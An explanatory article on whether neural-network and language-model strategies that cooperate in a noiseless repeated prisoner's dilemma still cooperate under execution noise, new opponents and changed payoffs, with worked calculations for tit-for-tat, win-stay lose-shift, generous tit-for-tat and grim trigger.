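# Do neural-network strategies that cooperate in a fixed repeated game still cooperate under noise and change?

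## Repeated games, learned strategies and the ways an environment can change

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use this game to study how cooperation can arise between players who each pursue their own payoff. In the early computer tournaments, the players were short programs written by hand. Researchers now let neural networks play as well, and networks trained only for a high score often end up cooperating. Many of these results come from tests under the same conditions as training, with the same payoffs, familiar opponents and no mistakes. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the networks would still cooperate if those conditions changed.

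Suppose two trained networks play 200 rounds against each other and cooperate in every one. They then play a second match, which is identical until round 101, when the first network chooses to cooperate but a fault carries out a defection instead. The second network now faces a history that never came up in the first match. It may retaliate, the first network may retaliate in turn, and they may not cooperate again in the remaining 99 rounds. Or the second network may ignore the defection, and play continues as before. The first match cannot show which will happen, because neither network defected in it.

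### The game and its payoffs

The table gives the points that a player earns in one round.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns more whatever the opponent does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but two players who both defect get 1 each instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, add the usual further condition that T + S < 2R (here, 5 < 6). Without it, two players could earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout.

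In a repeated game, defecting now can reduce a player's later score. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability p, and that the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. A player who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − p) points in total. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation does at least as well when p is at least one half. An opponent who copies the player's last move is easier to exploit, because the player can defect, cooperate for one round while the opponent defects, and then defect again. Repeating this pattern gives an expected total of 5/(1 − p²), and steady cooperation does at least as well only when p is at least two thirds.

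Long games permit cooperation without forcing it. However long the game, if both players always defect, each is giving the best reply to the other. If both know which round is the last, the argument for cooperating can fail completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains this by backward induction. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. Cooperating in the round before then cannot affect what happens in the last, so both defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument assumes that the players are perfectly rational and know this about each other. People in long games of known length mostly do not follow it until the final few rounds.

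### Strategies as rules for every history

A strategy gives an action, or a probability of cooperating, for every possible history of the match. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a player could face any of 4^(t−1) histories in round t. There are 256 possible histories in round 5, and by round 200 the number has 120 digits. Two players who always cooperate see only one of these histories in each round.

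A rule of that size is too large to write out as a table, but the classical strategies use very little of the past. Mathieu and Delahaye describe any deterministic rule that depends only on the previous round with five letters, one for the opening move and one for the reply to each of the round's four possible outcomes. That gives 32 rules. Replacing the letters with probabilities gives the players in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), each described by five numbers. The networks are repeatedly compared with six hand-written strategies. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and each pair in a heading gives the player's own last action first.

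| Strategy | Opening | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | C | C with chance 1/3 | C | C with chance 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last action. Generous tit-for-tat does the same but sometimes cooperates after a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Its row in the table simplifies this slightly. Under the one-round rule, two defectors would start cooperating again if noise flipped both their actions in the same round, whereas true grim trigger would keep defecting.

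The one-third in the generous row comes from a formula that Molander derived in 1985. It sets the chance of forgiving at the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which here are 1/3 and 1/2. More forgiveness than that would let stingier strategies do better against the generous player than they could against tit-for-tat. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the formula and then gives 25 per cent for these same payoffs; the formula yields a third.)

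### Where a network's strategy comes from

Instead of using the table, a neural network calculates an action by passing the history, encoded as numbers, through layers of adjustable weights. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used a small network of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. It has 17 inputs. Twelve show whether the opponent's first two moves and each player's latest two were C or D. Four more count both players' cooperations and defections so far, and the last is the round number. The network has one inner layer, with as few as five units. If the history records an accidental defection by the opponent, that move drops out of the recent-move inputs after two rounds, but the count of the opponent's defections stays one higher until the match ends. The weights determine how much the higher count affects the network's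 later moves.

A recurrent network doesn't need such a hand-picked summary, because it carries a set of numbers from round to round and updates them with each outcome. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) used a recurrent network with 128 of these numbers, in matches of 100 rounds with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

Harper and colleagues found the networks' weights by evolutionary search, although their paper's title includes the term "reinforcement learning". The search starts with 40 candidate strategies and plays each against a large set of opponents. It keeps the 10 best, refills the population with mutated and recombined versions of them, and repeats this for 500 generations. The tournament networks were selected for the points they scored, so any cooperation they show is there because it earned points against those opponents.

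Reinforcement learning in the narrower sense trains a single network on its own experience. In the version that Weis and colleagues call A2C, the network also estimates how many more points it will score from the current position. Training makes an action more probable in similar positions if it turns out better than the estimate, and less probable if it turns out worse. The learner played half its matches against another learner and half against five-number strategies drawn at random. It received no label for its opponent and could identify it only from the play.

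*Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (2019) took another approach, training networks to predict a player's next action from the history of games between people. A strategy must also turn such predictions into choices. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) describes one way to do this in PREDICTOR, a tournament strategy that models its opponent during a short exploration phase, simulates future play and picks the action that does best in the simulation. Weis and colleagues' second training method is similar. Their recurrent network learns to predict observations, rewards and actions, including its own. Before each move, it simulates 15 rounds ahead and shifts its predicted choice towards the action with the higher simulated return. The researchers then retrain it on the resulting matches.

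Experimenters usually do not train the language models they study. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave each model a prompt in every round. It contained the rules and payoffs, the full list of earlier rounds, and a request for the next choice. The prompt used neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect". The strategy here is the model together with its prompt, and changing the prompt can change how the model plays. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) notes that the instructions heavily influence play, and its experiments use the most consistent of several wordings from a pilot study.

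### What can change

With noise, accidents like the one in round 101 happen regularly. Under execution noise, each chosen action has a fixed chance of being switched to the other one before it takes effect. Perception noise leaves the action unchanged but distorts what the opponent sees. After an execution error, both players can hold the same record of the match, and it agrees with the payoffs, but after a perception error their records differ, and each may think the other defected first. Experimenters also have to decide whether a player knows about its own errors. In a version by Sugden, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the player does know and can make up for a mistaken defection by cooperating more afterwards.

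*Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reviews tournaments with noise levels of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Even 1 per cent is a serious test, because two players take 400 actions in 200 rounds and the chance that noise alters none of them is about one in fifty.

Introducing a new opponent changes who the network plays against but not the rules. How unfamiliar that opponent is depends on the training. A strategy defined by five numbers is ordinary for the learners of Weis and colleagues but could be very unfamiliar to a network that has only played against a copy of itself. The opponent can also change in the middle of a match. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 100 rounds against one fixed opponent with 100 rounds against a shuffled series. In the shuffled condition, the prompt also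 leaves out any history with the particular opponent, which a strategy like tit-for-tat needs, so the two conditions differ in both the opponents and the information available.

Changing the payoffs or length of a game changes the game itself, so a drop in cooperation may be the sensible response. If the reward for mutual cooperation falls from 3 to 2, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but taking turns at exploitation yields an average of 2.5 per round, more than mutual cooperation does. Changing how a game ends can also change its length. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* compares games of exactly 50 rounds with games that have a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, which last 20 rounds on average. For language models, a change in wording is also a change in the environment, even though the payoffs stay the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims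 from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps a 10-round game fixed and varies only the persona, the framing of the instructions and the format in which the model receives its history.

Conditions can also change during play, sometimes because of what the players do. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) models a shared environment whose state depends on how much the players cooperate. In one configuration, a poor environment gives a harmony game, in which cooperating is the better choice anyway. As cooperation improves the environment, the game shifts towards a prisoner's dilemma and the temptation to defect returns. The players are Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. They are not neural networks, so they serve only as a comparison. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation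 under Changing Rewards* (2026) changes the rewards while its agents are still learning. In one of its test games, agents collect coloured coins on a grid, and an agent that takes the other's coin gains 1 point while the owner loses 2.

### Frozen strategies and agents that still learn

Each of these changes can be studied in two ways. The experimenter can freeze a trained network, so that its weights no longer change, and move it into the new setting, which tests whether its strategy carries over. Or the agent can learn in the changed setting from the start, which tests whether its training procedure can produce cooperation there. A network that stops cooperating after the first flipped action might have learned to forgive if it had trained with noise. And an agent that learns to cooperate in a noisy game doesn't show that a strategy learned without noise would still work when noise was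 added. Harper and colleagues trained some networks without noise and others with 5 per cent noise, then froze them all and entered them in a noisy tournament. Noise was new only to the networks trained without it.

A network with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. Weis and colleagues froze one of their recurrent networks, and it still adjusted to its opponent within a match because the numbers it carries from round to round kept changing. A language model with a growing history in its prompt can do the same. How far a frozen network can adapt depends on its inputs. Harper and colleagues' network has 17 inputs, none of which are payoffs, so if an experimenter changed the payoff table and kept the same opponents, the network would play exactly as before and only its score would change.

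### Cooperation rate and payoff per round

The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which a player cooperates. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) computes the rate for each round across all players, which also shows when cooperation drops. Affonso computes separate rates for rounds after the opponent cooperated and rounds after the opponent defected. These two rates describe a player's strategy better than one overall rate. Small conventions can affect all of these figures. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* counts an answer as a defection if the program still cannot read it after one retry, so formatting errors would look like a lack of cooperation.

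Studies with noise must also state whether the cooperation rate counts chosen or executed actions. If two players always choose to cooperate but noise flips 5 per cent of their actions, the chosen rate is 100 per cent and the executed rate is about 95 per cent. This five-point difference is the direct loss, which the flips cause before either player reacts to them. Only a further fall would indicate a change in how the players respond.

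Payoff per round is a player's total points divided by the number of rounds, and it can rise while cooperation falls. Suppose a network plays 200 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. If the network also cooperates in every round, its cooperation rate is 100 per cent and it earns 3 points per round. If it cooperates for 100 rounds and then defects for 100, its cooperation rate falls to 50 per cent and its payoff rises to 4 points per round. The opponent's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, so the two together earn 5.5 points per round instead of 6.

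## What cooperation in a fixed game shows

When two copies of tit-for-tat play 200 rounds without noise, both cooperate throughout and score 600 points each. The same happens with two copies of always cooperate, of grim trigger, or of win-stay, lose-shift. All four strategies open with cooperation and keep cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation. No other situation comes up in noiseless self-play, so the scores and cooperation rates don't show how the strategies differ.

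Several other strategies share this record. A deterministic rule that looks back one round cooperates fully with its copy if it opens with C and answers mutual cooperation with C. Its other three replies can be anything, so eight of the 32 possible rules qualify. Pairing different rules from this group doesn't tell them apart either, because they also cooperate fully with one another. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) pairs tit-for-tat with grim trigger as an example of an equilibrium with cooperation in every round.

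The strategies behave differently from one another once an opponent defects. The table shows how many times each strategy cooperates in 200 rounds, first against a copy of itself and then against opponents that follow a fixed script.

| Opponent | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the strategy | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Defects in every round | 200 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
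| Defects only in round 101 | 200 | 199 | 101 | 101 |
| Defects only in rounds 101 and 102 | 200 | 198 | 199 | 101 |

An opponent that always defects doesn't separate tit-for-tat from grim trigger, since both cooperate once and then defect for the rest of the match. A single defection in round 101 doesn't separate grim trigger from win-stay, lose-shift, since both defect from round 102 on. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps defecting because it earns 5 points each round against an opponent that has gone back to cooperating. If the opponent defects again in round 102, win-stay, lose-shift earns only 1 point in that round and returns to cooperation. Of these three scripts, only the double defection separates all four strategies.

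### Histories that never arise

A neural network produces an action for any history, including histories that never came up in training. If a network and its copy have learned to always cooperate, the network's reaction to a defection no longer affects its score, so further training for score does not favour one reaction over another. The reaction depends on what the network learned earlier, when it still sometimes defected, and on what actions the weights adjusted for cooperative histories happen to produce for other histories.

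A match with 200 rounds of cooperation fits tit-for-tat and a strategy of always cooperating equally well, so people can easily read too much into it. In the experiments of *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, people built simple models to fit the histories of repeated games. When several strategies fitted equally well, they tended to infer one that punishes defection.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, show how little a perfect record of cooperation can reveal about a player's strategy. They had five language models play every possible pairing, including each model against itself, and told them that the match would last at least ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round. They also asked each model separately for its opening move and for its move after each possible outcome of the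 previous round, 50 times per question. The table gives the number of times each model chose to cooperate. As before, each pair in a heading gives the player's own last action first.

| Model | Opening | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
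| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, the only outcome that occurred in their matches, so in the matches they all appeared to play the same strategy. Their responses to other outcomes differed, most of all after a round in which the model alone had defected. GPT-4o answered as grim trigger would, defecting after any defection by either player, while Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after a round in which it alone had cooperated. Llama 3.3 sometimes cooperated even after such a round.

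### Estimating the response to each outcome

Pal and colleagues wrote the previous round into the prompt themselves, so they could test responses to outcomes that never came up in play. Experimenters can do the same with other networks. If a network has a fixed set of inputs, they can set those inputs to describe a match that includes a defection, as long as any running counts agree with the recent moves. They have to feed a recurrent network the whole history, round by round. If a network chooses deterministically, repeating one history 50 times adds nothing, so experimenters need to test it on many different histories that end in the same outcome.

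The four response rates leave out how a strategy responds to rounds before the last one. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after mutual cooperation if the opponent had exploited it in the round before. The amount of history shown can also change how often a model cooperates overall. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that seven language models cooperated in 99 to 100 per cent of rounds when they saw one previous round. When they saw ten, one of the seven, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated in 23 per cent.

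Instead of forcing histories, researchers can let a network play and count its responses. Its cooperation rate after a given outcome is the share of times it cooperated in the next round. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) calculated these rates from tournaments with the standard payoffs. In one tournament, the language models GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash played alongside a random player and a program that guesses its opponent's strategy. After mutual cooperation, all three models cooperated about 99 per cent of the time. After only the opponent had defected, GPT-4o mini cooperated 47 per cent of the time, Claude 63 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent.

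Researchers can't count how often a network cooperates in situations it never faces. In another of these tournaments, each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round. Payne and Alloui-Cros could not calculate how GPT-4o mini responded after its own defections, because the match always ended before its next decision. The model retaliated five times after an opponent's lone defection, and its 17 per cent cooperation rate in that situation implies only six decisions in all. Longer matches would provide more decisions after an opponent's defection, but might still not provide any after the network's own. A network that always cooperates never reaches a round that follows its own defection, whatever the opponent does, unless the experimenter overrides one of its actions.

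Pal and colleagues also object to treating such counts as a strategy. The models in the tournaments saw up to 20 earlier moves, so each rate averages over very different situations. An opponent's first defection after ten rounds of cooperation counts the same as a defection by an opponent that has defected all along. Romero and Rosokha (2023) explain that researchers who study people face a similar choice between asking players for their strategies and inferring them from play. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, did both with the same people. Statistical methods recovered the strategies fairly well from the players' choices, but only under certain conditions.

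Counting works only if the scripted opponents sometimes defect without provocation. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for trained agents, includes partners that cooperate until the agent defects and then retaliate permanently. An agent that always cooperates never triggers the retaliation, so playing against these partners doesn't show how it handles a defection. Another partner in the collection plays tit-for-tat but occasionally defects when it should cooperate, which creates histories where a cooperating agent faces a defection. Affonso used 13 scripted opponents, including one that chooses at random and one that does the opposite of the model's last action.

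Models that behave alike against a cooperative opponent can behave differently against a random one. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. But this kind of test can't show whether a model can restore cooperation with a responsive partner, because a random opponent doesn't react to the model's moves.

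### Cohen and Holland's tournament

Cohen and Holland (2024) went beyond self-play and compared the same networks in several settings. In *Deep Learning and the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, published in the *National High School Journal of Science*, they conclude that deep-learning models succeed in static situations but lack the strategic abilities needed in dynamic ones.

The two researchers rebuilt the first tournament of Robert Axelrod, the political scientist whose competitions made tit-for-tat famous. They filled gaps where the original documentation was lost, and then added three networks. Each network had the task of predicting the opponent's next move:

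- A feedforward network, with two inner layers of 16 units, received each player's last three moves, points and share of cooperation, together with the round number and a statistical test for random play.
- A convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short stretches of a sequence, received all the earlier moves of the match.
- A recurrent network received the same kind of sequence, up to 200 moves long.

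The sequences all had to be the same length, so Cohen and Holland filled the empty places before the first move with ones, which stood for cooperation.

A hand-written rule turned each of the network's predictions into an action. It selected cooperation if the predicted chance of cooperation was above 50 per cent and defection otherwise. Cohen and Holland had first tried cooperating with a probability equal to the prediction, but this produced more mistaken defections and lower scores.

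Cohen and Holland ran the tournament with 14 different line-ups, and each pair of players met twice for 200 rounds. When only the three networks took part, they cooperated perfectly. When Cohen and Holland excluded this line-up from the results, the networks' lead shrank, but the recurrent network still came first and the convolutional network came third. They then gave every action a 5 per cent chance of switching. The recurrent network fell to third, the feedforward network finished in the middle and the convolutional network came last. Scores also fell sharply in the networks-only line-up.

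### How much of the result comes from the design

Choices made outside the networks contribute a good deal to the perfect scores. In round 1, the convolutional and recurrent networks receive only padding, which looks like a long history of cooperation. If a network predicts further cooperation from this, the rule cooperates. When both players cooperate, the round adds another cooperation to a history that contains only cooperation, so the input stays the same through round 200. Repeating one prediction for all 200 rounds is therefore enough for a perfect match. The feedforward network's inputs change, but it also only has to keep predicting that a partner who has never defected will cooperate.

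Cohen and Holland acknowledge that the padding pushes the convolutional network towards cooperation, but argue that the padding isn't to blame for the network's shortcomings, because it did better with this padding than with zeros. That is a fair defence of the tests the network failed, but it leaves open how much of the cooperation came from the padding.

The copying rule also limits how much accurate predictions can help. Suppose a network predicts tit-for-tat perfectly, and noise turns one of the network's cooperations into a defection. Tit-for-tat will defect in the next round. The network predicts this and the rule copies it, so both players defect. Unless noise flips another action, this repeats until the end of the match. The network earns 1 point per round even though all its predictions are correct. If it had cooperated once after the accident, it would have lost that round but returned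 to 3 points per round afterwards.

This is why the three networks' prediction accuracy, above 90 per cent in each case, is weak evidence of how well they choose. Cohen and Holland make the same point when they explain the gap between the networks' prediction accuracy and their tournament results. The accuracy is also hard to judge without a baseline. If the opponents cooperate in nine rounds out of ten, a program that always predicts cooperation is right 90 per cent of the time.

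The fall in the rankings is also hard to interpret. The recurrent network took part in seven of the 14 line-ups, the convolutional network in five and the feedforward network in four, so they did not all face the same opponents. According to its caption, the noisy ranking covers all the data, whereas the earlier first and third places exclude the networks-only line-up. A strategy's rank also depends on how the others perform. *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about a study that revisits Axelrod's second tournament, reports that tit-for-tat did not win when the researchers entered every strategy available to them, more than 250.

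In the networks-only line-up, only the noise changed, so its effect is easier to isolate. If all three networks had kept choosing to cooperate, the flipped actions would have lowered the average payoff only from 3 to about 2.95 points per round. A sharp fall therefore suggests that the networks responded to accidental defections by defecting.

This still doesn't show that deep learning can't cope with noise. Cohen and Holland don't describe any network that was trained with noise, and they deliberately left reinforcement learning out of their argument. Networks trained to score well rather than to predict have kept high ranks in noisy tournaments. A Q-learner came first in one of Cohen and Holland's noisy tournaments, though they discount this because it received more information than the other players.

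They attribute the failures to the network changing its environment by entering it. Other strategies react to its moves, creating histories missing from the training data, and retraining on those histories changes its moves again. To illustrate this, they retrained a version of the convolutional network between tournament rounds. Its accuracy became nearly perfect each time but fell when the next data arrived. The problem is real, but this experiment again measures prediction rather than the quality of the network's choices. The recurrent network also still ranked first among other strategies without noise, so the evidence that reacting opponents caused the failures is weak.

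The results do support a narrower claim: perfect cooperation without noise does not show that a strategy will do well with noise. Three networks that learned to predict moves, combined with a rule that copied their predictions, cooperated perfectly with one another without noise but did much worse when 5 per cent of actions went wrong.

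## How noise affects known strategies

The direct loss explained only a small part of the points that Cohen and Holland's networks lost under noise. Simple hand-written strategies under the same conditions provide a baseline for judging that fall. When noise flips 5 per cent of actions, their calculated long-run cooperation rates in self-play range from 95 per cent for always cooperate to 5 per cent for grim trigger. Tit-for-tat, which won both of Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates only 50 per cent of the time. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low noise drastically reduces tit-for-tat's performance, and that adding some unconditional generosity corrects this.

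### One accidental defection

Suppose two copies of a strategy have cooperated for 100 rounds. In round 101, noise turns the first player's cooperation into a defection, and no other error follows. Each cell of the table gives the first player's action, then the second player's.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Generous tit-for-tat (one possible course) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
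| 101 | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 102 | C, D | D, D | D, D | C, D |
| 103 | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| 104 | C, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |

After an error, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting because each copies the other's last move. They average 2.5 points per round instead of 3 until another error occurs. Two grim-trigger players earn 1 point per round from round 102 on.

If two win-stay, lose-shift players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. The player that defected earns 5 points and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

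When one player in a generous tit-for-tat pair defects by accident, the other retaliates with probability 2/3. If it does, the first player retaliates in turn with the same probability, and so on until one of them forgives. The expected number of further defections is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + …, which adds up to 2. A win-stay, lose-shift pair also defects twice more after an accident, but it loses more points because both defections fall in the same round. A pair earns 6 points in a round of mutual cooperation, 5 if one player defects and 2 if both do. Including the accidental defection, a win-stay, lose-shift pair loses 5 points per error, and a generous tit-for-tat pair loses 3 on average.

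### The calculation for frequent errors

At 5 per cent noise, a new error often occurs before the players have recovered from the last one. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, set out the standard way to model these errors. With an error rate of ε, a strategy that would cooperate with probability p instead cooperates with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). At 5 per cent noise, a player who would always cooperate does so with probability 0.95, and one who would always defect cooperates with probability 0.05.

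When both strategies look back only one round, the probabilities for the next round depend only on the current outcome, so the match is a Markov chain with four states. For two win-stay, lose-shift players, the chances of moving from one outcome to the next are as follows.

| This round | Next: C, C | Next: C, D | Next: D, C | Next: D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
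| C, D | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |
| D, C | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |
| D, D | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |

After mutual cooperation, for example, both players choose to cooperate, and the probability that both actually do is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Errors make every transition in the table possible, so the chain settles into the same long-run distribution whatever the opening moves were.

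Suppose two win-stay, lose-shift players each have an independent 5 per cent chance of playing the opposite of the action they choose. Whatever happened in the previous round, their next actions match with probability 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, the chance that neither or both make an error. Both choose to cooperate after a matching round and to defect after any other round, so in the long run they choose cooperation 90.5 per cent of the time. After errors, the rate at which they actually cooperate is 0.95 × 0.905 + 0.05 × 0.095, or about 86.5 per cent.

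Generous tit-for-tat needs only one equation because it responds only to the opponent's last action. It cooperates with probability 0.95 after a cooperation and 0.95 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.35 after a defection. If both players cooperate at a long-run rate x, then x = 0.95x + 0.35(1 − x), which gives 87.5 per cent.

Grim trigger needs no equation. Once an error has set it off, both players choose defection for ever, and the only cooperation left is the 5 per cent that happens by accident. (The one-round version of the rule reaches about 7 per cent, because two simultaneous errors can restart it.)

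The next table gives the long-run results in self-play at two noise levels. The rates count executed actions unless the heading says otherwise.

| Strategy | Chosen, 5% noise | Executed, 5% noise | Payoff per round, 5% noise | Executed, 10% noise | Payoff per round, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 95% | 2.95 | 90% | 2.89 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 91.7% | 87.5% | 2.86 | 78.6% | 2.74 |
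| Win-stay, lose-shift | 90.5% | 86.5% | 2.78 | 75.6% | 2.60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 50% | 2.25 | 50% | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 5% | 1.15 | 10% | 1.29 |

Always cooperate has only the direct loss from noise, because it never reacts to anything. A network that executes 95 per cent cooperation in self-play at 5 per cent noise therefore doesn't retaliate against accidents, but it may not retaliate against anything else either. The cooperation rates of generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift differ too little to identify a network's strategy from one 200-round match, where chance typically moves the rate by more than a percentage point. Grim trigger's executed cooperation rate doubles when the noise doubles, although it still never chooses to cooperate.

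### Why tit-for-tat falls to one half at any noise level

For two tit-for-tat players, the equation is x = (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x), which simplifies to 2εx = ε. So x is one half for any error rate above zero.

Errors between two tit-for-tat players are as likely to restore cooperation as to destroy it. The players can be in steady cooperation, alternating defections or steady defection. A single error turns either steady pattern into the alternating one. The next error leads to steady cooperation if the player who was about to defect makes it, and to steady defection if the other player does. The pair therefore spends a quarter of its time in steady cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in steady defection. More noise makes the pair switch patterns more often but doesn't change these shares. Weighted by these shares, the payoffs average 2.25 points per round.

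But the match begins in steady cooperation, which takes a while to break down when noise is low. The expected cooperation rate in round t is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t. Averaging this over the whole match gives the following rates for tit-for-tat in self-play.

| Length of match | 1% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 95% | 79% | 68% |
| 50 rounds | 81% | 59% | 54% |
| 200 rounds | 62% | 52% | 51% |
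| Long run | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At 5 per cent noise, tit-for-tat trails win-stay, lose-shift by about 8 points after 10 rounds and about 34 points after 200. It would look robust in a test with 10 rounds and 1 per cent noise, and a short match can hide the same weakness in a network.

Five of the eight one-round rules that cooperate fully with a copy of themselves in a fixed game cooperate less when there are rare errors. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, list the long-run cooperation rates in self-play of all deterministic one-round rules as errors become very rare. Always cooperate, win-stay lose-shift, and a rule that defects only after mutual defection still cooperate fully. Two other rules fall to three quarters, tit-for-tat and another rule to one half, and grim trigger to zero. Even a test with very little noise can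 therefore separate strategies that have identical records without noise, provided the matches are long enough.

Errors also affect which strategies spread in a population. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, a 2025 paper, finds that if players can use only deterministic rules based on the opponent's last action, any error stops repeated play from favouring cooperation. Of the four such rules, only tit-for-tat rewards cooperation and punishes defection. Rules that also use the player's own last action can tolerate low error rates.

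### How much to forgive

More forgiveness ends a chain of retaliation sooner, but it also lets the opponent gain more by defecting. If we ignore noise, 1/3 is the highest forgiveness level at which an opponent gains nothing by defecting against generous tit-for-tat.

Let g be the chance of forgiving a defection. An opponent that defects once after mutual cooperation gains T − R = 2 points. If it cooperates in the next round, it gets S instead of R with probability 1 − g, for an expected loss of 3(1 − g). After that, cooperation resumes. The defection brings no net gain as long as 2 ≤ 3(1 − g), so g can be at most 1/3.

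An opponent who always defects gets 5 points when the generous player forgives, which happens with probability g, and 1 point otherwise. Its average score, 5g + (1 − g), stays at or below 3 as long as g is at most 1/2. The limit of 1/3 is stricter, so it is the one that applies.

Many theoretical papers use a simpler game, in which a cooperating player pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. In this game, both limits equal 1 − c/b, the level Baek and colleagues use for generous tit-for-tat.

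At 5 per cent noise, generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness level of 1/3 is slightly too generous. An opponent that always tries to play the opposite of its own previous move earns about 2.91 points per round against it, more than the 2.86 that another generous player would earn. Lowering the forgiveness level to about 0.29 removes this advantage.

Even at a safe level, forgiveness lowers a strategy's payoff against an opponent that will never cooperate. The table gives both players' long-run payoffs per round when the opponent is always defect, again at 5 per cent noise.

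| Strategy | Its own payoff | The defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.20 | 4.70 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 0.80 | 2.45 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.68 | 2.93 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.10 | 1.33 |

Against the defector, generous tit-for-tat earns 0.3 points less than tit-for-tat, but it gains about 0.6 points per round in self-play. The defector still earns less than it would by cooperating. Molander's claim that generosity need not invite exploitation is about this incentive, although the generous player still earns less than the defector.

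Win-stay, lose-shift has a more serious problem, which is that it tries cooperation again every other round against a constant defector. Without noise, the defector alternates between 5 points and 1, for an average of 3, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation. With 5 per cent noise, it earns 2.93, more than the 2.78 that win-stay, lose-shift earns against a copy of itself. Murase and colleagues find that win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium in their simpler game if b is at least 2c. The corresponding condition here is that T + P is at most 2R, which the standard payoffs only just meet because both sides equal 6.

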